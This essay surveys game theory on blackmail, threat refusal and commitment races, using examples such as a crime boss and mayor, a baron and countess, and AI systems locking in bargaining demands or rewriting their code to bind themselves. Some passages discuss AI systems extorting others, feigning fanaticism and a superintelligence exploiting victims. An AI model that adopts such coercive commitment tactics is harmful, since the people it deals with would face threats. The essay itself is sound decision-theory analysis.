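A policy of refusing threats and a policy of making them both lead to losses only when the other side doesn't give way. The usual argument for an asymmetry is that a refuser loses nothing when no threat comes, whereas a committed demander loses every time someone refuses. That is true, but a demander also loses nothing when a threat succeeds. Any advantage therefore depends on how much each side stands to gain and lose, which determines how sure it must be that the other will adapt.

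A demander insists by committing to its threat, and the target gives way by making an exception and paying. A target insists by refusing everyone, and the demander gives way by foreseeing this and making no demand. The next table compares insisting with giving way. It includes Soares and Fallenstein's example of a researcher who demands $100 million from an AI system and threatens a market crash that would cost each of them $150 million.

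| Who insists | Gain if the other side adapts | Loss if it does not | Share of others that must adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime boss | 20 | 1 | 1 in 21 |
| Mayor | 10 | 90 | 9 in 10 |
| Baron | 10 | 100 | 10 in 11 |
| Countess | 10 | 90 | 9 in 10 |
| Researcher with the virus | $100 million | $150 million | 3 in 5 |
| AI system | $100 million | $50 million | 1 in 3 |

The baron and the countess are in nearly symmetrical positions. The crime boss has an enormous advantage over the mayor, and the AI system has a clear advantage over the researcher.

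The refuser has a small built-in advantage. Suppose the demander receives exactly what the target pays, *D*, and each of them would lose *H* if the demander carried out the threat. Each side gains *D* if the other gives way. But a target who pays has already lost *D*, so refusing puts only a further *H* − *D* at risk, whereas a demander who stays away loses nothing, so making the demand puts the whole of *H* at risk. The target therefore needs less confidence than the demander that the other side will give way, and the gap widens as the demand grows relative to the harm. The countess barely benefits, because the baron asks for so little. The demander has the advantage instead if he would lose less than *H* − *D* by carrying out the threat, as the crime boss would.

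Kokotajlo has suggested other differences that may favour restraint. Real agents seldom start out as consequentialists in his narrow sense. People have both inherited and learned defences against exploitation, and AI systems may acquire some too, so *r* may be large from the beginning. A bully therefore wastes resources on fights and may provoke others to unite against him in advance. Kokotajlo also observes that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. Policing can thus deter kidnappers even if every family would pay.

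Dai found this less reassuring. Governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often, and AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might handle threats no better. He also thought exploitation could become much worse. Exploiters today have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, but a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to it and hand everything over.

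### Interchangeable programs

The story of the hypnotised mayor comes from an online post, *Can a pre-commitment to not give in to blackmail be ...*. In one reply, a commenter makes the case for symmetry by treating the boss and the mayor as two programs. The boss's program outputs 1 if he blackmails the mayor and 0 if he doesn't, and the mayor's outputs 1 if she gives in and 0 if she refuses.

| Boss's program | Mayor's program | Result |
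|---|---|---|
| Blackmail only if she would then give in | Refuse a program of that kind | No threat |
| Always blackmail | Refuse a program that responds to refusal, give in to any other | She gives in |
| Always blackmail | Always refuse | He carries out the threat |
| Run her program to see what she would do | Run his program to see what he would do | Neither program ever finishes |

The commenter argues that the ones and zeros could stand for anything. If someone proved from the programs alone that a target can always protect itself by committing to refuse, swapping the labels would turn this into a proof that a blackmailer can always succeed by committing to blackmail. Any solution at that level of abstraction therefore has to treat the two sides alike. *The Blackmail Equation* similarly words the two vows to match. The baron vows to tell if the countess doesn't pay or tries to stop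 him, and she vows never to pay if he blackmails her or tells anyone.

Two very capable agents would not simulate each other forever, because they would see that it wasted resources. The commenter guessed, with much less confidence, that they would look for a compromise. If each could threaten the other, they might exchange favours. If only one could make threats, the midpoint might be that this agent made half as many threats and the other always gave in, a result the commenter disliked but could not rule out.

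But swapping the labels doesn't change either side's payoffs. In a collision, the mayor would still lose a further 90 and the boss would still lose 1. The argument shows that the form of the commitment alone gives refusal no advantage, but refusal could still have an advantage because of what each side stands to lose.

A similar dispute arose over Yudkowsky's way of dividing $10, which makes it unprofitable to demand more than the $5 he considers fair. A critic pointed out that the other player could use the same method on him, by checking which division he considers fair and punishing him more the further it is from the one the player prefers. Yudkowsky would then have an incentive to change his idea of fairness, just as his own policy gives others an incentive to lower their demands.

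Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents would not reward an opponent for being one step more sophisticated, and that he would reject anything less than $9 from someone who played that way. The critic answered that this rule is itself a standard of fairness that other agents may not share, and that the player who refuses also gets no money. Yudkowsky's method works smoothly if both players start from the same standard, but he does not explain in his reply why they should.

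### Who is threatening whom

In the countess's game, it is easy to tell who is making the demand because both start at zero and the baron wants her to pay. But suppose she had agreed to buy a horse from him for 10 and had taken it home. If she then refused to pay, she would be trying to gain 10 at his expense, and he could describe his insistence on the money as a refusal to let her cheat him. The choices and the size of the stakes might be the same as before, but the *baseline* would be different. The baseline is the outcome against which each side measures what the other is doing to it.

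Armstrong looked for a definition of blackmail by inventing more stories about the baron and the countess. In one, the baron gives their love letters to an assistant, who is to publish them unless the countess hands over a vase. Publication would embarrass the baron too, so the arrangement makes sense for him only as a way to change what she does, and she would much rather he couldn't make it. These two features seem to define blackmail.

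They also fit cases that look like ordinary, if unpleasant, business. The countess owns the left sandal of a winged pair. The baron has no use for the right one but hurries to buy it before she can, so that he can sell it to her at a high price. In another version, he already owns it and has told his servants to give it to charity, but cancels the gift for the same reason. Later, having spent 19.98 pieces of silver on getting a sandal made, he vows to take no less than 20 for it. He then realises that his true costs were nearer 200, so 20 would be a bargain for her. In each case, he does something only to get money from her, and she would prefer that he had not.

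Armstrong concluded that the main difficulty is choosing the default, meaning what would have happened otherwise. A demand is extortion if carrying out the threat would leave the target worse off than the default. If the default is that the sandal goes to charity, the baron makes the countess worse off by keeping it. If the default is that people keep what they own, he has only declined to give something away. This definition does not depend on whether the demander's cause is just, and Armstrong noted that many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement could count as extortion, depending on the default.

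Another suggestion was to ask what reputation would be best for the target. People are better off if others know that they never give in to extortion, but worse off if others know that they never trade. If the baron knew that the countess would never buy the sandal from him, he would leave it in the shop and she could buy it herself, so by this test his purchase is extortion. But if another customer would have bought it first, she would lose the sandal by refusing, and the same purchase would be a trade. The test still requires working out what would have happened.

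*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a discussion of the same problem, tentatively identifies the default as whatever involves spending fewer resources purely as a means to something else. This would explain why buying a sandal one doesn't want is suspicious. But it would also make a shopkeeper's purchases suspicious, since shopkeepers buy goods only to resell them.

Armstrong thought having a default mattered more than choosing exactly the right one, since people can adjust once they know what it is. That works for people who live under the same laws and customs. But two AI systems built separately may have clear defaults that conflict.

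### Two standards of fairness

This is how the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example end up at war. One considers it bullying to demand more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, while the other uses the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* as the limit. Both are well-known ways to divide the gains from an agreement between two parties. The Nash solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

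The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions often agree, but not always. Suppose two systems are dividing 12 units of computing power, each unit is worth the same to either system, and the second system can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives each system 6, because 6 × 6 = 36 is the largest product they can reach. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first system 8 and the second 4, so that each receives two thirds of the most it could have gained, which is 12 for the first and 6 for the second.

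If the first system follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they insist on 8 and 6 units when only 12 are available. Each is a refuser by its own standard but a committed demander by the other's. This can happen even if neither wants more than it considers fair, so telling them to give in only to fair requests would not help. If they held each other's standards, the first would insist on only 6 and the second on 4, leaving 2 units over. The danger arises because each has adopted the standard that favours it, whether by calculation or by chance.

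Agreeing on a standard might not be enough. Both solutions measure gains from what each side would have without an agreement, so the systems must also agree on that baseline. If the first system measures from a peaceful status quo and the second from the war it has threatened to start, they can apply the same formula and get different answers.

### Which bargainers spread

How common stubborn agents are depends partly on how well they do against everyone else. Economists have studied this with evolutionary models, in which successful ways of bargaining spread because people copy them or because those who bargain badly drop out.

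In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) models pairs of agents dividing a pie. *Obstinate* agents demand a fixed share whoever they meet. *Sophisticated* agents recognise the other agent's strategy and adapt to it. They take whatever an obstinate agent leaves them and split the pie equally with each other. If two agents' demands add up to more than the whole pie, neither gets anything.

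When everyone knows the size of the pie, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only stable result is an equal split. These agents closely resemble refusers, because they reject any offer of less than half, even from someone who can't back down. Sophisticated agents correspond to exception-makers, and obstinate agents who demand more than half correspond to committed demanders.

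Fair obstinate agents can keep out a more demanding newcomer only if there are enough of them. Suppose they make up a share *f* of the population and the rest are sophisticated, so everybody gets half a pie. As in the mayor's game, the newcomer profits only from those who adapt to him. If he demands nearly everything, he gets almost a whole pie from the sophisticated agents and nothing from the fair ones. He averages about 1 − *f*, which is less than half a pie only if *f* is above one half. If he demands 60 per cent, he averages 0.6(1 − *f*), which is less than half a pie if the fair agents make up more than a sixth of the population.

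Ellingsen also found a result less favorable to refusal. If the size of the pie is uncertain enough, sophisticated agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some of their meetings end in conflict. Ellingsen's 1995 working paper of the same name summarizes this as "flexibility attracts greediness". Adapting is useful when nobody can be sure in advance what there will be to divide, and greedy agents can take advantage of those who adapt.

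The equal split may be fragile even when the pie is certain. In *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (2004), Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents who bargained in random pairs for 50,000 rounds, sometimes copied more successful agents, and occasionally switched to a random strategy. When only obstinate strategies were available, nearly everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so. When the sophisticated strategy was also available, the equal split repeatedly collapsed.

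In one typical run, almost everyone was a fair obstinate agent until shortly before round 20,000. A substantial number then became sophisticated. This made no visible difference, because the two kinds of agent split the pie equally with each other and earned the same. Around round 23,000, a few agents happened to start demanding everything. They earned a lot from the sophisticated agents, and others copied them until hardly anyone was left who would give in. Nearly every meeting then ended without an agreement. The equal split took almost 10,000 rounds to recover.

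The population lost less when agents could copy from a larger group. When they updated every 50 rounds and each copied the best of five others, the average payoff was 0.297 of a pie. It would have been 0.5 if every meeting had ended in agreement, so about four in ten meetings must have failed. When agents could copy the best agent in the whole population, the average rose to 0.46 because they abandoned failing strategies faster.

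Refusers face the same danger of drift. When no boss commits, an exception-maker does exactly as well as a refuser, so nothing stops refusers from becoming exception-makers by accident or carelessness, and nobody notices the change until someone can gain by committing.

Birds may play a version of this game. Some cuckoos and cowbirds lay eggs in other birds' nests and have been seen destroying the nest if the host throws out the foreign egg. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, modelled three types of host: those that accept the egg at once, those that accept one only after the parasite has retaliated, and those that never accept. Retaliation benefits the parasite only against the second type, because the first accepts without it and the third never accepts. As with exception-makers and refusers, the second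 type does at least as well as the third, and better if any parasites retaliate.

The strategies in the model keep cycling. While few parasites retaliate, conditional hosts do best and spread. Retaliation then becomes advantageous and spreads too, which makes it better for hosts to accept at once. When most hosts do, parasites no longer need to retaliate, and the cycle begins again. These hosts learn by losing a nest, whereas the mayor only has to watch a video, but in both cases retaliation is rewarded by targets that give in once they learn that refusal is punished.

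Other models give little reason to expect competition to eliminate stubbornness. *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining* (Abreu and Sethi, 2003) assumes that fully rational bargainers lose some payoff because of their sophistication. However small the loss, a stable population has to include some agents who follow fixed rules. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) describes a class of bargaining procedures under which a population ends up moderately tough.

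Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) found an asymmetry that favours refusal in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who refuses a tiny offer loses little, so she has little pressure to learn to accept it, but the proposer loses nearly the whole sum. Responders therefore persist in their mistake for longer, and proposers may learn to offer more. In the mayor's game, the mayor is under more pressure to learn than the boss. A mayor who wrongly refuses a committed boss loses 90 more than she had to, while a boss who wrongly threatens a refuser loses only 1, so mayors would learn to pay long before bosses learned to stop threatening.

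Even in the Ultimatum Game, evolution eliminates responders who are committed to rejecting low offers if proposers can't directly observe the commitment, according to *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003). A mayor committed to refusing threats is in the same position if the bosses can't observe that commitment.

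## What each side must know about the other's policy

A private oath to refuse threats cannot deter a crime boss who never hears of it. If he can see the refusal, it may work even if it comes late, as it did for Parfit's slave, who became a threat-ignorer after the threats had begun.

### Making a commitment known

Schelling considers a commitment that the other side can't see or understand a needless loss of flexibility. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000, and shows the seller the bet. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But a seller who knows about the bet can also offer the third party a small sum to cancel it. The buyer therefore needs the seller to see the bet and the third party to be hard to reach.

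People often commit themselves by staking their reputation. Schelling points out that this requires others to learn both what a negotiator first demanded and what he finally accepted. A union leader who promises his members $2 an hour can't hide a settlement of $1.60, but a mayor can easily hide a payment to a blackmailer, since she is paying for secrecy. Her public vow never to pay therefore puts little of her reputation at risk, and the blackmailer knows this.

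The blackmailer can also communicate his commitment more easily. He chooses his victim and can send her a single video after he has bound himself, whereas she has to convince every possible blackmailer beforehand, without knowing who they are.

Not receiving messages can also be an advantage. Schelling notes that when two people bargain by letter, someone known to be out of reach can't be deterred by the other's commitment, so the other has to hold back. A boss could post his demand and then sail away for a month. The mayor could likewise never open her post, since a threat she hasn't read can't make her pay. But this protects her only if the boss knows she doesn't open it. Otherwise he waits for money that never comes, and then exposes her.

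### A slightly unreliable view

Economic models of commitment usually assume that the second player sees exactly what the first has done. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if there is even a slight chance that the second player misperceives the first player's move.

The game below comes from a laboratory test of his result. The leader chooses left or right, and then the follower does. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

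| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays left | (4.80, 2.40) | (1.60, 0.80) |
| Leader plays right | (6.40, 3.20) | (3.20, 4.80) |

The follower does best by copying the leader. The leader earns 1.60 more by playing right than left, whatever the follower does. So if they choose at the same moment, both play right and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the leader's choice before making her own, the leader plays left, she copies him, and he gets 4.80.

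Now suppose she gets a report of his choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain he will play left, she will treat a report of "right" as an error and play left anyway. But then he can switch to right and get 6.40, so she has no reason to be certain. If she is certain he will play right, she ignores reports of "left" and plays right, and he can do no better than to play right too. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. The leader gets 3.20, the same as if she couldn't see his choice at all.

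Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random with certain probabilities. Suppose the leader plays left 99 per cent of the time. A report of "right" is then as likely to be false as true, so the follower does equally well with either response. If she plays left after about 49 per cent of such reports, the leader has no reason to change his behaviour either. He earns 4.78 on average, almost as much as when she sees him perfectly. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria for Bagwell's original payoffs, which give the players the same incentives as in this example, and found one with a high chance of commitment as long as the report is right at least three times in four.

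Both equilibria are possible, and theorists disagree about which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a way to choose between them that favours the leader. But when other economists simulated players who learn or evolve, most of their models led to the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with 120 economics students in Berlin, in three groups of 40. Half of each group played as leaders and half as followers, for five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. In the groups with unreliable reports, each leader stuck his choice inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip, which determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or false report on the outside. The follower wrote her reply on the sealed envelope before opening it. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with the less reliable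 report.

| Chance of a false report | Leaders playing left in the first round | Leaders playing left in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 per cent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 per cent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 per cent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

If Bagwell's equilibrium described their behaviour, leaders would have learned to play right. Instead, they learned to play left, because followers generally believed the reports. Followers who received a report of "left" played right in only 16 of 212 cases. (Huck and Müller suspected that some leaders with a perfectly visible choice stopped playing left because they were bored.)

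A follow-up by Müller, *The quality of the signal matters*, found that followers responded to the quality of the report rather than to knowing that the leader had moved first. This suggests that a target gains more from making its refusal visible than from making it early.

The experiments are less reassuring about a mayor who meets one boss once. The students could learn over several rounds. In the first round with a 10 per cent error rate, most leaders didn't trust the follower to act on the report. The game was also very simple. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition* (Hildenbrand 2010), a survey of such experiments, reports that the leader's advantage appeared almost perfectly when each player had two options but much less clearly when each had twenty. Noise may not be the cause, since leaders in larger games of this kind seldom get their full advantage even when followers see everything.

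### How much the boss needs to see

In the mayor's game, suppose some bosses see her policy perfectly before they choose and the rest have to guess. If the rest guess that she makes exceptions, they will commit, and refusing is better only if more than nine bosses in ten can see her policy. If the rest guess that she refuses, they stay away, and refusing is better even if only a few bosses can see her policy. Those few would exploit her if she made exceptions, so she has a positive reason to keep refusing, which she lacked when no boss could see her policy.

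Bagwell's problem arises if every boss has a slightly unreliable view of the mayor's policy. Suppose one boss in a hundred commits to a threat whatever he hears, and the others hear a rumour about her policy that is wrong one time in a hundred. If these others are all certain that she refuses everyone, they will dismiss a rumour that she makes exceptions. Their certainty therefore weakens her reason to refuse, because she could make exceptions without attracting their threats and would lose only 10 to the boss who commits regardless.

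A mixed equilibrium, in which one mayor in 1,981 makes exceptions, again restores most of the protection. A boss who hears that a particular mayor makes exceptions should then think there is a 1 in 21 chance that the rumour is true, so threatening her would exactly break even. If bosses threaten about one in ten of the mayors rumoured to make exceptions, mayors have no reason to change policy. They lose about 1.1 each on average, compared with 10 if they all made exceptions and every boss expected it.

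Mayors don't have to choose at random for this to work, as long as bosses have some doubt about what mayors will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that such doubt nearly always exists. Bagwell's argument requires the second player to be so sure of the first player's choice that she would learn nothing by looking. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that commitment can benefit the first player if the second player can't avoid seeing it or has something to gain by looking.

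Suppose bosses believe that 5 per cent of mayors make exceptions. A rumour that a particular mayor does is then about 84 per cent likely to be true, so bosses act on it. With the same error rate and the same one boss in a hundred who ignores rumours, a mayor who always refuses loses about 2 on average, and one who makes exceptions loses about 9.9. Refusal is now clearly better, because bosses who are unsure of a mayor's policy have a reason to heed rumours about it.

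A follower may still not bother to learn the leader's policy if doing so is costly. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games a small cost of observing the leader leads to the same payoffs as if the follower could not observe the leader at all, although the leader's advantage returns if players are not perfectly rational. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies contests in which the follower can choose, at a cost, how precisely to observe the leader. These contests have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of committing first.

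The crime boss has especially little reason to investigate whether a mayor would refuse. If he would otherwise threaten every mayor, checking saves him only the 1 he would lose on each refuser. If he would otherwise leave them all alone, because at least 20 in 21 refuse, checking helps him only with the mayors who would pay, who are at most one in 21. A perfect investigation is therefore worth at most about 0.95 to him. It can be worth up to about 9.1 to the baron, who would lose 100 by threatening a refuser. So the crime boss, who is harder to deter, is also less likely to find out that a mayor would refuse.

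### Blindfolds

Some demanders might deliberately avoid learning the other side's policy. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay on commitment races objected that a commitment is useless unless its maker can communicate it, and that the other side can prevent that communication by committing not to look. In a game of Chicken, a blindfolded driver can't see whether his opponent has thrown out the steering wheel, so if both drivers are blindfolded, neither gains by throwing out his own.

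Blindfolded drivers may still crash, so the commenter suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car has swerved. If both drivers had one, they would be playing the original game again, but with no reason to remove their steering wheels.

Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to one with only a blindfold, because only the first can still respond to what the other does. But if both expect the other to bring a scanner, both may leave theirs behind and crash. He thought putting on a blindfold was much like making a commitment. The driver commits to acting on what he already believes, and hopes the other will see this and give way.

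The commenter wasn't convinced that the scanner would lose. Leaving the scanner at home helps a driver only if his opponent knows he has done so. Likewise, being out of reach helps Schelling's bargainer only if the other side knows he is. A blindfold stops its wearer from being influenced, but it influences the other driver only if he sees it.

For the mayor, a boss who has blindfolded himself is a committed demander. A boss has an incentive to put on the blindfold if he expects to meet exception-makers who will notice it. If they don't notice it, they will assume he is an ordinary boss who might back off, and they will refuse him.

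### Reading and simulating code

An AI system that can read or run another's code doesn't have to rely on rumours about its policy, so a refuser whose code is open to inspection can deter such a demander without telling it anything. But the demander can decline to read the code. Kokotajlo pointed out that this doesn't stop the refuser from inspecting the demander.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence, based a solution on this. It argued that an agent that wants to avoid being influenced only has to settle its commitments before it simulates anyone else. Until then it can think for as long as it likes, unless it uses so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it. That exception matters to a refuser, because very long reasoning may make it too complicated for demanders to predict.

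The post's author first gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. The main worry was that an agent still deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine another agent accurately. Three days later, the author reported a more serious flaw. An agent that refuses threats could decide to yield to anyone who committed to a demand before they could have known it would yield. This exception seems harmless, since nobody who qualifies for it could have been encouraged by it. But if many agents adopted it, demanders could win by committing before they learned the others' policies, and the race to commit first would resume.

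The exception would cover a boss who went to the hypnotist without studying the mayor. But by Samin's argument about boulders, the mayor should still refuse him if he went because he expected mayors in general to pay.

A strategist who makes a stone with "Threat" written on it can also hide that he made it. A commenter on the post thought this trick would defeat itself, because if strategists had made most of the stones people encountered, people would come to suspect every stone, even those with no trace of their origin.

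Suppose one boss in a thousand is a born fanatic, but one in fifty behaves like one. Then 19 out of 20 apparent fanatics are impostors, which is enough for the mayor to refuse them all without knowing which ones are real.

She does need to know how common born fanatics are, and she can learn the rest only by seeing or predicting how many bosses behave like them. The first few impostors may therefore succeed before anyone notices the pattern. With a new kind of AI system, a target might have no record of how often such fanatics arise without anyone making them deliberately. It would have to rely on its prior, and a strategist who guessed that the target would take most apparent fanatics as genuine would have a reason to make a stone.

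### Locking in before checking

Agents that are able and willing to read each other's code may still need time to verify what they find. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 example, as with Schelling's letters, two AI systems can each commit to demanding 60 per cent before either can confirm what the other has done.

How often two systems collide depends on how long checking takes compared with the period in which they might commit. Suppose each commits to demanding 60 per cent at a random moment within ten days, unless it has already verified that the other has done so, in which case it settles for 40. If checking takes one day, they collide whenever they commit less than a day apart, which happens 19 per cent of the time. If both choose a moment in the first two days, the chance rises to 75 per cent. If both choose a moment on the first day, they are certain to collide. Each still has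 a reason to hurry, because it gets 60 per cent if it commits a full day before the other.

Faster checking would help, and so would an agreed waiting period before any commitment takes effect. But both work only if a system that sees the other's demand in time will settle for less, and it may refuse because settling could encourage high demands.

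## What it costs when neither side yields

Two AI systems that have each locked in a demand for 60 per cent get nothing, although each would rather have settled for 40. How often this happens depends partly on how reliably agents can bind themselves. Being able to commit more reliably helps an agent, but if both sides can do it, both may end up worse off.

### Trying to take everything

Suppose two sides have 10 units to divide. Each chooses, at the same time as the other, whether to try to bind itself to demanding all 10, and an attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If neither ends up bound, they split the units equally. If only one is bound, it takes everything, and if both are bound, they get nothing.

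If the other side is trying, a side that holds back gets 5 when the other's attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, so it averages 5(1 − *s*). If it tries too, it gets 10 when it alone is bound and 5 when neither is:

10*s*(1 − *s*) + 5(1 − *s*)² = 5(1 − *s*)(1 + *s*)

This is 1 + *s* times what it would get by holding back, so trying is better for any *s* strictly between 0 and 1. If the other side holds back, trying brings 5 + 5*s* on average, and holding back brings 5. Each side therefore does better by trying, whatever the other does.

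Both are then bound with probability *s*², and each expects 5(1 − *s*²).

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of deadlock | Each side expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 per cent | 4.95 |
| 0.5 | 25 per cent | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 81 per cent | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 98 per cent | 0.10 |

At *s* = 0.9, each side expects 0.95, though each could have had 5 if both had held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so either side could gain by breaking an agreement to hold back.

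Each side would also like a more reliable way to bind itself. If one side raises its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.99 while the other stays at 0.9, its average rises from 0.95 to almost 1, and the other's falls to less than 0.1. If the other side also reaches 0.99, both average about 0.1.

### Why nobody claims half

The example simplifies a model from Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, which circulated as a working paper in 2007 and was published in 2008. In the model, each negotiator can try to commit to any share. An attempt costs a little, and if it succeeds, it can't be undone. If both negotiators committed to half, their commitments would do no harm.

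But binding oneself to half gains nothing, because two unbound sides split equally anyway. If the other side is bound to 7, an unbound side can accept the remaining 3, while a side bound to 5 gets nothing. Like the mayor's policy of refusal when she and the boss choose simultaneously, a commitment to half is never better than staying flexible and is sometimes worse. If the attempt costs anything, it is always worse. And if neither side binds itself to half or less, any two commitments will clash, so a side may as well demand 10 as 6. Each side therefore chooses between trying to commit to everything and not trying, and trying is better as long as it costs less than 5*s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.45 when *s* is 0.9.

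When attempts never fail, more outcomes are possible. One side may bind itself while the other holds back and gets nothing, or each side may try with a certain probability. If an attempt costs 0.1, that probability is 98 per cent, so both are bound 96 per cent of the time. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only workable alternative to costly conflict was for one side to have authority over the other.

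Committing to half would be valuable if the other side expected it. Suppose one side is known to be trying to bind itself to exactly 5. If the other side succeeds in binding itself to 10, it gets 10 when the first side's attempt has failed and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10(1 − *s*). This is more than 5 only if *s* is below one half. At *s* = 0.9, trying for 10 brings an average of 1.4, including the times the attempt fails, while accepting half brings 5. Reliable commitments are therefore dangerous when both sides use them to take everything, but they can protect a fair share if each side expects the other to insist on one.

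### When backing down is costly

The threshold of one half also appears in an older model. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's ideas about commitment into a formal game. His negotiators are held to the demands they announce only by what they would lose if they backed down, such as a politician's votes. They don't know how large this loss would be when they make their demands, and each later learns only their own.

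Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates the model in a simple form. Each side has probability *q* of being unable to back down without losing more than the whole surplus is worth, in which case it won't back down. Otherwise it loses nothing by backing down. If the demands add up to more than the surplus, each side decides whether to insist or accept what the other has offered, and if both insist, they get nothing. For any *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which deadlock has probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock.

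Dutta gets the same threshold if both costs become public after the demands, and the reason is easier to see in that version. Suppose each side plans to ask for 5 of the 10 units, and one considers asking for almost 10. If it turns out to be free to back down, it can still take the 5 it has been offered, so it loses nothing by bluffing. If it turns out to be stuck, it gets almost 10 when the other side is free and nothing when the other is stuck too. At *q* = 0.3, that averages nearly 7, so it should bluff. At *q* = 0.7, it averages only 3, and an equal split can survive. But the equilibrium in which both ask for too much can also survive, and in that equilibrium they deadlock about half the time.

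In both models, the chance of deadlock doesn't depend on the size of the demand. Dutta argues that this is why extreme demands do so well. If the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, a larger demand can make the other side more likely to hold out. Suppose a government is bargaining over 10 units and backing down would cost it 2. If its opponent demands 6, the government can accept the remaining 4 and come out 2 ahead. If the opponent demands 9, accepting the remaining 1 would leave the government worse off than a deadlock, so it holds out. Dutta shows that when the costs are observed with slight errors, neither side demands everything, and that there is no deadlock if both sides face the same uncertain cost.

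Whether agents will demand everything depends on what binds them. Voters may forgive a small concession more easily than a humiliating one, so a moderate demand is more likely to succeed. But a program that blocks every concession binds equally whether it demands 6 units or 10. AI systems that bind themselves by rewriting their code would be closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's negotiators than to Dutta's.

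### Waiting for the other side to give in

In these models, the two sides meet only once, so if both insist, the surplus is lost for good. In many real disputes, they can keep waiting until one gives in. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model this by assuming that a small proportion of bargainers are obstinate and always demand a particular share, rejecting anything less. The rest are flexible but can pretend to be obstinate. An agreement is worth less the later it comes, so each flexible bargainer wants the other to give in soon.

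Suppose both demand 6 of the 10 units, and a day's wait takes 1 per cent off the value of an agreement. A flexible side that gives in today gets 4. Waiting a day costs it 0.04, but if the other side gives in meanwhile, it gets 6 and gains 2. The cost and the expected gain balance if the other side has a 2 per cent chance of giving in that day. In equilibrium each side gives in at exactly this rate, because the other would otherwise either stop conceding or concede at once. In general, side *i* gives in at the rate

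*rⱼ*(1 − *aᵢ*) / (*aᵢ* + *aⱼ* − 1)

where *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* are the shares the two sides demand and *rⱼ* is the rate at which the other side loses by waiting.

The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If one bargainer in a hundred is obstinate at the start, the probability that a side is obstinate reaches 10 per cent after 115 days without a concession and 100 per cent after 230 days, by which time every flexible bargainer has given in. If both sides are obstinate, which happens one time in 10,000, they never agree.

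The next table applies the same formula to larger demands, still assuming that one bargainer in a hundred is obstinate.

| Both demand | A flexible side expects | Average wait | Last flexible side gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | about 25 days | day 230 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | about 100 days | day 921 |
| 9 | 1 | about 400 days | after 10 years |

In each row, a flexible side gets the same on average as it would by giving in immediately. Holding out sometimes wins it more, but the losses from delay cancel out those gains.

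Demanding slightly less than the other side is an advantage. If one side demands 6 and the other 5.5, the greedier side has to give in at the start about 40 per cent of the time, because otherwise the more modest side would be the first to convince its opponent that it is obstinate. If only one bargainer in a million is obstinate, the figure rises to 78 per cent. Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as the share of obstinate bargainers approaches zero.

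This result is less comforting if many agents refuse threats. An agent that will never give in to an unfair demand, however long the dispute lasts, is obstinate in Abreu and Gul's sense, and the case for refusing threats implies that many agents should be like this. If three in ten on each side never give in and their demands clash, 9 per cent of disputes last for ever. Flexible agents would not reduce that number by being patient, because both sides in those disputes are obstinate.

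### Three kinds of loss

If two sides fail to agree on how to divide 10 units, they lose what they might have gained, but neither is worse off than before they met. Carrying out a threat, as when the baron exposes the countess, leaves both sides worse off than before they met.

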